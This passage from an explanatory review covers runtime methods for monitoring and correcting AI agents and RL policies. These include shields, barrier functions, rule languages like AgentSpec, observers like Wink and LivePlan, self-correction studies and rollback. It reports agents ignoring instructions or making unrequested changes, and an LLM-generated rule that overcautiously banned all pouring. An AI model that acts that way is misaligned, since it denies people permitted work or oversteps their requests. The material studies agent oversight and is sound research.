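For H = 100 and probabilities of 10%, 5% and 1%, the limit is 10 + 4.95 + 49.5, or about 64. Most of it comes from the rare runs with three or more interventions. This is a loose worst-case limit. The actual total for a run of this length can't exceed about 100, so the formula gives an operator no useful limit once ε₃ exceeds roughly 2%.

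To reduce the switching, Zhou and colleagues repair the trained policy. Their simple version trains it on the actions the policy and safety controller carried out together, until the safety controller no longer has to step in, but the policy then also learns the safety controller's clumsy driving. Their second version first adjusts the recorded trajectories to be as close as possible to what the original policy would have done, while keeping them safe, and then trains the policy on the result.

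| Car after the ice patch appears | Average speed (target 8 m/s) | Lowest speed | Average distance from mid-lane | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy alone | 8.0 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 1.7 m | 420 |
| With safety controller | 7.1 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.81 m | 454 |
| After simple repair | 7.5 m/s | 2.4 m/s | 1.1 m | 440 |
| After minimal repair | 7.9 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 0.63 m | 413 |

When Zhou and colleagues removed the ice, the policy from the simple repair still steered inward at that spot and briefly left its lane, while the minimally repaired one stayed in the lane. The test involved only one patch in one roundabout, but operators who can retrain their policy have another strong reason to repair it, because the safety controller is too slow for a real car, even though a simulator can wait for it. The controller took 0.39 seconds on average to solve its search problem, while the car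 needed a new action every 0.03 seconds.

### Shields

A shield moves the search to before deployment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) explain the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

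The engineer writes these requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always be true or must happen in a certain order, and adds a coarse model of the tank. A program then turns the requirements and the model into a game in which an opponent picks the worst inflow and outflow the model permits. It computes every state from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, whatever the opponent does. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to one of these states.

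The game for the tank has 602 states, and the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. From 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100. If the level were checked only when the tank was nearly full, the valve could not close in time.

Engineers can put a shield in front of the agent, where it supplies a list of permitted actions, or behind it, where it replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one. The second arrangement suits a frozen model because the shield requires no change to the policy. If the policy ranks several actions, the shield chooses the highest-ranked safe one. If none of them is safe, it chooses another safe action, which may be poor for the task.

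Building the model of the environment is the laborious part of shielding. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a toolkit that generates the model from a simulated grid world with a single command and computes the shield once, before training. In one of its examples, an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava, and the user sets a threshold for the acceptable risk. A physical environment such as a warehouse has no source code from which to generate a model.

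### The nearest safe action

Speeds and steering angles vary continuously, so the software can correct them by a small amount instead of choosing a different action from a list. A control barrier function h(x) helps to find that amount. It is a number that engineers compute from the state x of the machine, positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The correction is the solution of a small optimisation problem:

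choose the u that minimises ‖u - u_proposed‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ -α · h(x)

Here u is the action, dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that action, and α sets how fast the machine may use up its safety margin. Mathematicians call this correction a projection because it moves the proposed action to the nearest permitted one. Zhou and colleagues mention a 2019 method by Cheng and colleagues that similarly corrects a reinforcement-learning policy by the smallest change that satisfies a barrier condition.

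For example, a robot is driving at speed u towards a wall 4 m away, so its distance to the wall, h, shrinks at the rate u. With α = 0.5 per second, the condition becomes u ≤ 0.5 · h, or at most 2 m/s at this distance. If the policy proposes 3 m/s, the robot receives 2 m/s, the nearest permitted speed. A proposal of 1.5 m/s would go through unchanged.

The speed limit falls as the robot approaches the wall. If the robot always drives as fast as the rule permits, after two seconds it is about 1.5 m from the wall and limited to 0.7 m/s. In this model, it keeps getting closer to the wall but never touches it.

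### Repair by prediction

Simplex controllers, shields and barrier functions all rely on a model of how the machine responds to an action. *MORTAR* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a network to predict how well a run will meet its requirement, given the current state and the proposed action. It needs only the policy's inputs and outputs.

For each task and policy, they record 5,000 runs of 300 steps, adding random noise to the actions so that enough runs fail. A run's score is positive if the run met the requirement, and higher the more clearly it did so. Every step is labelled with the score of its run. The harmless first steps of a failed run therefore count as bad, a problem that Baidya and colleagues tried to avoid in their scorer.

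During deployment, the software tries to repair an action if its predicted score is below zero. It finds the small change to the action that would raise the predicted score most, makes that change, and repeats this up to three times, stopping early if the score becomes acceptable. It then scales the change down to avoid jerky movements. It doesn't look for the highest possible score, because an extremely safe action may neglect the task.

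Wang and colleagues tested MORTAR on five simulated robot-arm tasks. For each task they used two policies, one trained with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO and the other with TRPO. In three of the tasks they also tried a stricter tolerance, such as requiring a cube to land within 1.2 cm of its target instead of 2.4 cm. The table gives success rates in percent, without and with MORTAR.

| Task | PPO, standard | PPO, strict | TRPO, standard | TRPO, strict |
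|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a point | 99 → 100 | 66 → 69 | 100 → 100 | 71 → 73 |
| Stacking a cube | 100 → 100 | 86 → 92 | 100 → 100 | 80 → 83 |
| Peg in hole | 82 → 86 | – | 92 → 98 | – |
| Balancing a ball | 98 → 99 | 21 → 29 | 100 → 93 | 99 → 99 |
| Catching a ball | 100 → 100 | – | 97 → 99 | – |

The success rate rose in 10 of the 16 comparisons, stayed the same in five and fell in one, with an average gain of about two percentage points. The fall, from 100% to 93%, may be a misprint, since another table in the same paper gives 100% for that case. These are net changes, so some runs that would have succeeded without MORTAR may have failed with it, even where the overall rate rose. The safety requirement in these tests was also the goal of the task, so the results don't show how much task performance MORTAR would sacrifice when the two conflict.

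When Wang and colleagues ran an older repair method, Safe Exploration, on the same tasks, it lowered the success rate in ball catching from 100% to 70% with one policy and from 97% to 60% with the other. Under the strict tolerance, it lowered one policy's success rate at reaching a point from 71% to 21%. Safe Exploration assumes that an action's effect on safety is roughly linear, and they suspect that this assumption is too crude for a robot arm.

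MORTAR could have a subtler version of the same problem. Its search procedure comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. The search may therefore find an action that the predictor overrates rather than one that is safer. Results on the peg task hint at this, since a different search method lowered the PPO policy's success rate from 82% to 74% with three rounds of search and to 68% with a hundred. In several other comparisons, however, the longer search did better.

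The repair adds about 1.3 milliseconds to each step, which is fast enough for a controller that acts 60 times a second. The predictor works only for the task and policy it was trained on, so a new policy requires new recordings.

### What the guarantees cover

MORTAR offers no guarantee. The other three methods can, but their guarantees are proofs about a model and hold for the real machine only if the model is correct, the requirements are complete and a safe action exists.

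Suppose the robot is already moving at 3 m/s when it is 4 m from the wall, and its brakes can slow it by at most 1 m/s every second. It needs 4.5 m to stop, so it will hit the wall even though the formula gives a commanded speed of 2 m/s. The formula is only valid if the robot can change speed instantly. A model that included the braking limit would have kept the robot to about 2.8 m/s at this distance and started slowing it earlier.

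The tank example has the same weakness. If the inflow can reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres may cause an overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, so the proof guarantees nothing after such behaviour occurs. An overcautious model can also make the shield block safe actions. If the inflow never exceeded 1 litre per second, the controller could safely open the valve at up to 96 litres, but the shield would sometimes prevent it.

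Even with a perfect model, the guarantee covers only the written rules. For example, the rule about the wall would not stop the robot from driving into a box on the floor at 2 m/s.

The last condition is that a safe action must be available. A shield guarantees this if the machine starts in a state with a safe action, because it permits only actions that lead to another such state. A projection can fail when requirements conflict, for example if the wall limits speed to 2 m/s but a vehicle close behind requires at least 2.5 m/s. Zhou and colleagues' safety controller can detect several steps ahead that no safe sequence of actions exists. It then chooses the action with the lowest penalty, which isn't guaranteed to be safe.

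A retail agent can replace a wrong action more safely than a self-driving car can, because it can nearly always hold back a refund and ask an employee. This takes time but rarely does lasting harm.

### Rules before a tool call

The time to intervene in a language-model agent's action is after the model chooses a tool and before the tool runs. If the call is only malformed, a harness such as Sentry's can have the agent try again, but correcting a well-formed call with the wrong content requires a rule.

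Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language for such rules. Each rule names an event that activates it, one or more conditions, and a response. The response can end the run, ask a person, have a language model reconsider, or carry out a prescribed action. Their own example asks the user to confirm any money transfer to somebody outside the family. In the same notation, a retailer could require an employee's approval for every refund above 100 euros:

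```
rule @large_refund
trigger IssueRefund
check refund_above(100)
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The agent's refund of 60 euros for the opened kettle passes this rule, although the retailer owes the customer only 40. A limit of 50 euros would catch the error, but it would also hold up a correct refund of 60 euros for an unopened kettle. The buyer of an opened toaster that cost 45 euros would still receive 20 euros too much, because a limit keeps losses small but doesn't test whether the amount is right.

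To test that, the condition has to calculate the amount itself by taking the price in the order record and subtracting 20 euros if the customer has opened the goods. For the kettle this gives 40 euros, so the rule could replace the agent's 60 with 40 before the call goes out. If the only evidence that the kettle was opened is a message from the customer saying "I tried it once", a language model has to interpret the message, and the rule is then only as reliable as that interpretation.

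Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. A coding agent received 750 requests to do something risky, such as copying sensitive files, and tried to run code in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these attempts (79%). They flagged nothing in two of the 25 risk categories, where inspection showed that the agent's code did not contain the relevant fault. Without those two categories, the share is 91%, in line with the paper's claim of over 90%. Most of the remaining misses involved code that leaks secrets through side channels, where the rules flagged only 3 of 25 attempts.

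The researchers reviewed the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them (17%) harmless. The coding test contained no ordinary programming tasks, so this is its closest figure to a false-block rate. A larger share of the flags would probably be wrong with ordinary requests, where harmless programs are far more common.

The test with a simulated household robot did include safe tasks. The rules stopped the robot from completing any of the dangerous tasks, but its success on safe ones fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The disruption rate was therefore at least 7%, or about one in 14 of the safe tasks the robot would otherwise have completed. In the third test, a simulated car obeyed the traffic rules in all eight scenarios.

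Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, which makes the high block rates less surprising. In the coding and household tests, the danger came from the user's request. An agent's own mistake, like the kettle refund, is harder to describe in advance, and the tests give little evidence of how often hand-written rules would catch one.

### Rules written by language models

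Writing and updating rules takes work, so some developers have a language model do it. GuardAgent, an earlier system, generates code that checks whether another agent complies with the user's safety rules. To generate rules for AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, a description of each agent and its tools, three sample rules and, for two of the agents, a tenth of the risky cases. They tested the rules it wrote on the remaining cases.

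The generated rules stopped 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 71.0%. Almost every block was justified, in other words, but the rules missed 29% of the dangerous cases. (Elsewhere the paper gives 95.6% as the share of dangerous cases stopped, which doesn't fit with that recall.)

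Some rules were too narrow. One protected only the files named in the examples, and another applied a speed limit for fog and rain only to the fast lane. Others were too broad. Given the vague instruction to avoid unsafe results from pouring liquids, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. Newer models may well write better rules, but an instruction like "don't refund too much" would be just as ambiguous to them, and a cautious model might block every refund. Since the rules are short and readable, an employee can at least review them before they take effect.

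### Estimating the danger from past runs

A rule in AgentSpec reacts once its conditions are already true, which may leave little time to intervene. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), a later system from the same group, estimates how likely the agent is to end up in an unsafe situation from its current one. Experts first choose yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The software counts how often past runs moved from one state to another and converts the counts into probabilities. In one example, the stove was off and the robot was in the kitchen 184 times, and the next step was to turn the stove on in 31 of them, a probability of 17%.

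The software uses these numbers to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe. If the threshold is 0.9 and the estimate falls to 0.86, the software adds a warning to the agent's prompt or halts the run. It never picks a different action itself, so a warning helps only if the agent uses it well.

In seven simulated driving scenarios, ProbGuard warned of every violation in advance. At the setting that raised no false alarms, warnings came up to 15.8 seconds ahead, but in three scenarios they came less than a second ahead, and in one of those only a hundredth of a second. Stricter settings gave warnings up to 38.7 seconds ahead. With a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini, the added warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, but the agent completed about a fifth fewer tasks. Halting the run reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed even fewer tasks.

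The method also has a formal guarantee that, with enough recorded runs, the estimated probability is very likely to be close to the true one. In driving, collecting enough runs is infeasible because the required number of observations grows with the square of a factor that Wang, Poskitt and colleagues put at 10 to 100 million. They used 30 runs per scenario and acknowledge that this is far too few to certify anything.

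A retailer could record facts about each run, such as "the customer opened the goods" and "the agent has prepared a refund", and estimate the risk of an overpayment by counting how often runs with the same facts ended in one. The estimate would be useful only if the recorded facts included the date of the returns page the agent had read. Otherwise, the software would assign the same risk to a refund based on last year's page and one based on the current page.

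## Can a message put the agent back on course?

A rule can change 60 euros to 40 only if somebody wrote it in advance. Guidance needs less preparation. An observer, usually a second language model, reads the trajectory, names the problem and inserts a short instruction into the text the agent reads before its next step. The agent then chooses its next action itself.

For the opened kettle, the observer might insert this message before the refund goes out:

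> Your refund of 60 euros relies on last year's returns page. Your search results also include the current version. Open it and check the rule for opened goods before you issue the refund.

With this message, the agent knows which page was out of date and what to do next, but it still has to work out the refund. "Refund 40 euros" would be quicker, though an observer that had misread the price could make the agent pay the wrong amount. "Check your work" avoids that risk, but the agent might check the 60 euros against last year's page and find nothing wrong.

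The observer also needs some evidence of the mistake. Here, the search results include the current version. If the search had returned only the old page, an observer with access only to the trajectory would probably have missed the error too.

### Meta's coding agents

Nanda and colleagues tested giving guidance to coding agents that thousands of developers at Meta use. They first sorted the faults in hundreds of runs, many of which developers had marked "Dislike", into three classes. In specification drift, the agent ignores an instruction or makes changes that nobody requested. In reasoning problems, it gets stuck repeating a step. In tool call failures, it repeatedly passes wrong arguments or calls tools that don't exist.

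Classifiers built on a language model then checked about 42,800 production trajectories from a five-week period and found at least one fault in 12,499 (29.2%). The agent ignored instructions in 16.0% of the trajectories, failed at tool calls in 14.0%, made unrequested changes in 6.6% and got stuck in loops in 5.2%. The team accepted classifiers that were right in at least 80% of the cases they flagged, so the true share of faulty trajectories could be several points lower, or higher if the classifiers missed many faults.

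The correction system Wink runs alongside the agent. At fixed intervals, the harness sends the agent's trajectory to an observer while the agent keeps working. After each action, the harness checks whether the observer has replied. If the observer has found a fault, the harness adds its guidance to the conversation as a system reminder that the developer doesn't see. In one run, a developer had asked for a particular code-review tool in its thorough mode, but the agent started to gather the changes by hand. After a reminder that named the tool and the mode, the agent used them and finished the task.

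This arrangement keeps the agent from waiting, but the guidance may come too late. Nanda and colleagues noticed that some agents had already recovered by the time it arrived. A retailer couldn't accept late guidance on refunds, so it would have to hold each one until the observer replied.

For 15 days, the team switched Wink on for half of the live traffic. With Wink, 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% without it, and developers had to step in 4.2% less often per session. The text processed per session also fell slightly. These averages include sessions in which the observer found nothing to correct, so the effect on faulty sessions was probably larger. The team did not report whether the finished code was correct more often.

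Wink's headline recovery figure comes from a different analysis, in which an LLM judge read 10,554 runs where Wink had intervened, including up to 15 steps after the intervention. The judge counted a run as recovered if the fault had stopped and the agent was clearly making progress. Of the 5,194 runs with a single intervention, 4,723 recovered (90.9%), as did 4,238 of the 5,360 runs with several (79.1%).

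Like Sentry's check, this standard doesn't show whether the agent completed its task. The team also checked "tens" of runs by hand and found that 85.7% of the recoveries reported by the judge were real. If that rate applied to all single-intervention runs, about 78% of them would be confirmed recoveries, though some of the rest may also have recovered, because the judge counted doubtful cases as failures. Grouping runs by number of interventions also makes the single-intervention results look better, because a fault that persisted would often have triggered a second message. The recovery rate for all 10,554 runs is 84.9%.

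Nobody assessed comparable runs without Wink's messages. Ji and colleagues found that a third of the agents flagged by Sentry recovered without help, so Wink's messages probably caused only some of the recoveries that followed them.

The closest comparison comes from a separate experiment in which the observer checked every run but sent guidance in only some of them. It reported a fault in 18.6% of checks in runs without guidance and 15.1% in runs with it, a reduction of just under a fifth. Guidance can't prevent the first fault in a run, so the rate could not have fallen to zero. Still, the effect is much smaller than one would expect from a 90% recovery rate. The reported p-value of 0.00003 also overstates the certainty of the result, because the statistical test treats all checks as independent, although each run contributed more than five on average.

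Four team members also examined a sample of runs to see why guidance had failed. In 37% of the failures, the agent ignored the guidance. In another 22%, the agent ended the task too early, and in 19% a tool or the code editor broke down. Loops were the easiest fault to stop with one message (94.3%) but the hardest in runs that needed several (73.8%). Apparently, a single reminder is enough to end many loops, but the rest come from a difficulty that the reminder doesn't remove.

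### Rules that decide when to advise

Wink uses language models both to find a fault and to write the advice. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) argue that a model asked for advice tends to find a problem even where there is none. Their system, LivePlan, therefore uses fixed rules to find the problem and asks a language model, the advisor, only for the remedy.

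LivePlan oversees agents that fix reported software bugs. It turns each run into a graph of the agent's thoughts and actions, where a return to an earlier action is a backward edge. It also records the sequence of phases: navigating the code, reproducing the bug, patching and validating. It uses rules to detect ten patterns in these records, such as a cycle of repeated actions, a patch submitted without validation, or an unusually long stretch in one phase.

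Liu and colleagues set the limit for one phase at seven steps. In earlier runs without LivePlan, the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.6 steps when the agent fixed the bug and 7.6 when it didn't. These averages are so close that the rule must also interrupt many runs that would have succeeded anyway. Without help, MiniMax-M2.5, the strongest of the three agents they tested, solved 52.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real bug reports. Yet LivePlan intervened in 83% of its runs on that benchmark.

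LivePlan goes beyond guidance because it can also reject actions. It checks each action against its rules before the harness carries it out. If the agent is about to skip a phase or is caught in a cycle, the harness rejects the action and returns advice instead, up to five times in a row. For less serious patterns, the harness carries out the action and then returns advice.

Some of LivePlan's advice is ready-made, but if at least five steps have passed since the last consultation, the advisor writes a specific message based on the bug report, the latest steps and the previous advice. It proposes only the next step, because an agent may follow a long plan even when the plan is wrong. In one run, DeepSeek-V3 wrote an incomplete patch and then struggled with test scripts that wouldn't start. At step 22, the advisor told it to leave the tests and look at the central logic again, and it submitted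 a correct patch at step 33. Without LivePlan, the same model kept struggling with the scripts and gave up at step 55.

The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed without and with LivePlan. The last column covers only tasks on which two runs without LivePlan had the same outcome.

| Agent's model | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Pro, stable tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8 → 34.1 | 38.2 → 49.4 | 19.8 → 27.0 |
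| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2 → 28.4 | 37.8 → 48.4 | 8.9 → 18.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5 → 58.0 | 74.2 → 79.2 | 53.0 → 56.4 |

Across both benchmarks, LivePlan turned 244 failures into successes and 37 successes into failures. In 182 of the 244, it intervened more than once, and in all of them the first intervention came in the first third of the run.

Chance accounts for some of these changes. When DeepSeek-V3 ran the benchmark twice without LivePlan, about 40 of roughly 265 tasks had different outcomes. LivePlan turned 33 of the model's failures on that benchmark into successes. On tasks with stable outcomes, the gains are about 60% as large as on the full set. The smaller figure is probably the safer estimate, although leaving out the unstable tasks may remove the borderline cases in which advice helps most.

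The advisor was also a stronger model than the agent. GPT-5.2-Codex advised DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and M3 advised its predecessor, MiniMax-M2.5. Part of the gain may therefore come from the advisor solving the programming problem itself. Liu and colleagues did not test how many bugs the advisors would have fixed on their own, so an operator can't tell from these results whether to add an advisor or switch to the stronger model.

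Comparisons on SWE-bench Pro suggest that both the timing and the content of the advice matter. Ready-made messages alone raised the three models' success rates by 1.7 to 5.8 percentage points. Advice from the same advisors every five steps, with no rules, raised them by 2.0 to 13.0 points, but 44 runs that had succeeded without the advice failed with it. With LivePlan, 11 such runs failed. A third method, SAGE, which has the advisor rewrite the whole plan after a first run, lowered the success rate for two of the three models.

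Liu and colleagues examined the spoiled runs by hand. Some had already taken a different course before the first intervention. In others, the agent had originally succeeded by luck, with hardly any navigation or validation, and the advice to work through the proper phases confused it. Agents also followed only part of the advice or got distracted by side issues such as the test environment. The team reports that in nearly all of LivePlan's regressions, the advice was correct but the agent failed to carry it out.

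One LivePlan example suggests that correct advice can still come at the wrong moment. MiniMax-M2.5 was still navigating the code when LivePlan intervened at step 14, and the advisor named all five changes needed to fix the bug. The agent made some of them, later undid a correct one, and submitted an incomplete patch. Without LivePlan, it kept navigating until step 24, by which time it had gathered everything it needed for a successful patch.

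### Diagnosing a failed run before the next attempt

*AgentTether* diagnoses a run after it fails, then guides up to three further attempts. The test runs came from τ-bench, a benchmark in the same family as τ²-Bench, and the hardest were in its Banking part. In one Banking run, a customer wanted to deposit a $25 cheque and then close the account. The agent left the amount out of its call, so the deposit failed and the account had to stay open. When the agent reflected on the failure on its own, it blamed the account information and repeated the faulty call.

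The mistake that makes a run fail often happens well before the run ends. Qwen3.7-max failed 83 of the 97 Banking tasks, and in 78 of those runs it took a wrong action or omitted a required one. Half of these mistakes came at least four required steps before the end, and the earliest came 26 steps before the end.

To find the critical part, AgentTether divides the run into units, each containing what the agent read, its reasoning, its action and the result. It links units that are consecutive or that share something, such as a customer record or an error message. One detector compares each unit with patterns learned from 21,143 successful runs, mostly from command-line and programming tasks. Another looks for units that are unusual compared with the rest of the run. A language model then receives the most suspicious units with their neighbours, follows the links backwards, and names the cause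 and the turning point.

The system then turns this diagnosis into a few instructions at the start of the next attempt. They describe the kind of action and the condition it has to meet, but give no exact values. For the kettle, the instruction might be "Use the current returns page when you calculate a refund for opened goods." The system also keeps a record of which faults the agent has already fixed, so that fixing one doesn't reintroduce another.

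The suspicious units included the first wrong or missing action in 56 of the 78 runs. However, the highest-scoring unit was typically 5.5 units away from that action, hardly better than the 6.0 from simply favoring the latest part of the run. Removing the detector trained on successful runs lowered the share of repaired Banking tasks from 59% to 28%. Locating the error slightly better can hardly explain such a large drop by itself, so it isn't clear what the detector contributes.

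Even a correct diagnosis influences the agent less as the next attempt goes on. In 173 guided attempts across all parts of the benchmark, 99% of the agents followed the instructions immediately after receiving them, 71% were still following them at step 5, and less than half were by step 13. AgentTether therefore repeats the relevant instruction when the agent strays from it. It adds the reminder to a tool result or, if the agent is about to end the conversation too early, inserts it as if it came from the user.

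The study includes plain reruns as a control. The table shows how many of the initially failed Banking tasks each method repaired within three attempts.

| What the agent received before trying again | Qwen3.7-max (83 tasks) | GPT-5.4 (86 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | 15 |
| The benchmark's verdict on the failed run | 17 | – |
| Its own reflection on the failure (Reflexion) | 22 | – |
| AgentTether's instructions at the start | 39 | 52 |
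| The same instructions, with reminders | 49 | 56 |

Full guidance repaired 27 more tasks than plain reruns for Qwen3.7-max and 41 more for GPT-5.4. This is much stronger evidence for guidance than Wink's recovery rate, because it counts completed tasks and accounts for those a second try would have repaired anyway. In the Retail part, plain reruns repaired 23 of 26 failed tasks, and AgentTether repaired only two more.

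The reminders repaired 13 Banking tasks that the initial instructions had not, but they also undid three repairs that the instructions alone had made. In those three, the agent received an average of 29 reminders, compared with 11 in the tasks that benefited. Repeated warnings about a necessary step seem to have made the agent revise its plan when it should have acted.

AgentTether retried only the runs that the benchmark had marked as failed, so the study has no disruption rate. A retailer would often not know that a run had failed until a customer complained. A real bank or shop would also have to undo the first attempt before starting a second. If the agent had already sent the 60 euros, a correct refund of 40 in the next attempt would add to the loss.

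### An agent told only to reconsider

Asking the agent to review its own work requires no observer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models of that time. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, without any new information. Accuracy fell in almost every test. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

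Earlier studies had reported gains from the same procedure, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions then rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, because a right answer could no longer be changed to a wrong one. Without the correct answers, the model had to judge its own answers, which it couldn't do reliably.

In another reported success, the request to revise contained task details that were missing from the original instructions. When Huang, Chen and colleagues put those details into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%. Similarly, if a retailer's observer keeps telling agents to use the current returns page, that sentence belongs in the agents' standing instructions.

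Later work suggests that the difficulty depends partly on whether the work appears to be the model's own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often leave an error in their own output but correct the same error when it comes from outside. This blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an average of 64.5% for 14 open models and recommends having the model review its work in a fresh session, where the work no longer appears as its own. An observer that runs separately has the same advantage, even if it uses the same model as the agent.

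The broad negative conclusion of 2023 no longer holds. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports gains both with and without outside information, though those with it were more stable. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found the largest improvements on problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. On logic puzzles of this kind, reviewing its answers raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% without making any correct answer wrong. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model corrected 12.75% of all answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong.

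Stav and colleagues did not test whether the extra computation would have helped as much if used in another way. This matters because Huang, Chen and colleagues had found that a majority vote over nine independent answers solved 88.2% of the mathematics problems, while debate between copies of the model, with the same number of answers, solved 83.0%.

Zhang (2026) tested 29 open models in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* and found that the effect of asking a model to reconsider its answer depends heavily on the model and the task. Reconsidering lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on cause and effect. On the reading questions, all five wordings of the request lowered average accuracy, and a neutral one lowered it the least. More forceful requests to change the answer caused more errors than they corrected.

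Zhang also gives a formula for the net effect. If A is the share of first answers that are right, R the recovery rate and D the disruption rate, then

change in accuracy = (1 - A) · R - A · D

Llama 3.1 70B answered 89.3% of the reading questions correctly at first. After a general request to reconsider, it corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy fell by about 1.1 percentage points (10.7% · 35.0% - 89.3% · 5.4%) because the model had many more right answers to lose than wrong answers to correct. If it had been right only half the time at first, the same two rates would have raised accuracy by 14.8 points. The more accurate an agent already is, the fewer right answers it can lose before such a request lowers its accuracy.

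Most of this research concerns single questions. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) points out that it covers isolated tasks or short series of attempts, not agents that work for a long time. Such agents also receive new information from their tools, which the models in these tests did not. The Banking results are the closest test here of an agent left to diagnose its own failures. Reflection repaired 22 tasks there, the same number as plain reruns.

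The retail agent might still correct the refund if the harness sent only a request to reconsider, because the agent could search again and open the current returns page. It would then learn the new rule from the page, and the request would have helped only by prompting it to look.

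## Can a wrong step be undone and tried again?

Once the bank has sent the 60 euros, a message to the agent can no longer prevent the overpayment. The harness can still return to a checkpoint and let the agent try again, but by then the decision is in the agent's conversation, the refund in the shop's order database, the money in the customer's account, and a confirmation e-mail in the customer's inbox.

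To restore the conversation, the harness deletes everything after the checkpoint, so the agent reads only what it had read by then. This is always possible if the harness has kept the text. To restore the outside world, the harness needs a saved copy of each affected system or an operation that reverses the change. If neither exists, someone has to compensate by taking a new action that offsets the old one, such as asking the customer for 20 euros.

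| Measure | Agent's conversation | Order database | Customer's account | E-mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the conversation | No refund yet | 60 euros refunded | 60 euros | Sent |
| Restore the conversation and the order database | No refund yet | No refund | 60 euros | Sent |
| Compensate | Refund and mistake both visible | 60 euros refunded, 20 reclaimed | 40 euros, if the customer pays | Sent, then a correction |

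If the harness restores only the conversation, the agent may send the correct 40 euros on top of the 60 it already sent. A bank can catch a repeated transfer if it carries the same reference number, but *ACRFence* (2026) points out that a restored agent may generate a new number, in which case the bank treats the transfer as new.

Some agent frameworks avoid repeating an action in the simplest cases. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes tests in which an agent had to make one charge and a counter recorded how many it made. Restoring a saved session in OpenAI's agent framework did not repeat the charge, and neither did a stray "resume" command in LangGraph, another widely used framework. However, to try a wrong step again, an operator needs a fork, which starts a second run from an earlier checkpoint, and the tests did find a violation after a fork.

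Compensation comes from database research. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, a long job split into steps that each have a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order. The order matters for the refund because an agent that has closed the case must reopen it before it can correct the payment. *POLAR* (2026) describes two agent systems built on similar ideas. In SagaLLM, a language model writes the compensating actions when it plans the workflow, and in STRATUS, an undo agent keeps a stack of executed actions that it can reverse.

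*Can You Undo It?* (2026) classifies each action before it runs as one that allows exact restoration, allows compensation, is difficult to recover from, or is irreversible. A note in the shop's own order record would usually allow exact restoration, a refund allows compensation, and an e-mail is irreversible. It argues that an undo command alone does not justify letting an agent act unsupervised. The operator also needs the earlier state, permission to restore it, a tested way of doing so, and protection for later work. If the shop restored this morning's order database to remove one refund, it would also lose every order received since.

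Few agent systems can undo a wrong step and try it again. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### Rerunning from before the mistake

Rollback is easiest when the mistake exists only in the conversation. Dubey tested this case with the agents that report totals. When the coded checks flagged a run, the harness returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts and let it continue from there, with a new model call for every later step. An independent scoring program, whose answers never appeared in the prompt, checked whether the new total was right.

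The experiment covered 55 runs with wrong results. Dubey repeated each variant three times and averaged the results.

| What the agent received after the rollback | Runs recovered | p-value against plain rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain rerun) | 16% | – |
| The name of the failed check, without values | 45% | 0.0005 |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% | 0.035 |
| The finding, with values | 36% | 0.019 |
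| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 0.17 |
| An adaptive choice of repair | 21% | 0.61 |

The plain rerun controls for the effect of resampling, so the hint accounts for about 29 percentage points of the 45%. Dubey compared five variants with this same control, which raises the chance that at least one looks better by luck. The usual correction divides the 5% significance level by five, giving a limit of 1%, and only the named check meets it.

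When the finding included values, the agent recovered 36% of the 55 runs, compared with 45% when it didn't, even though the values included the correct total in 26 runs. The difference is only about five runs, and Dubey compared each variant only with the plain rerun, so the result doesn't show that withholding values is better. It does suggest that most of the benefit comes from making the agent check its work at the right point.

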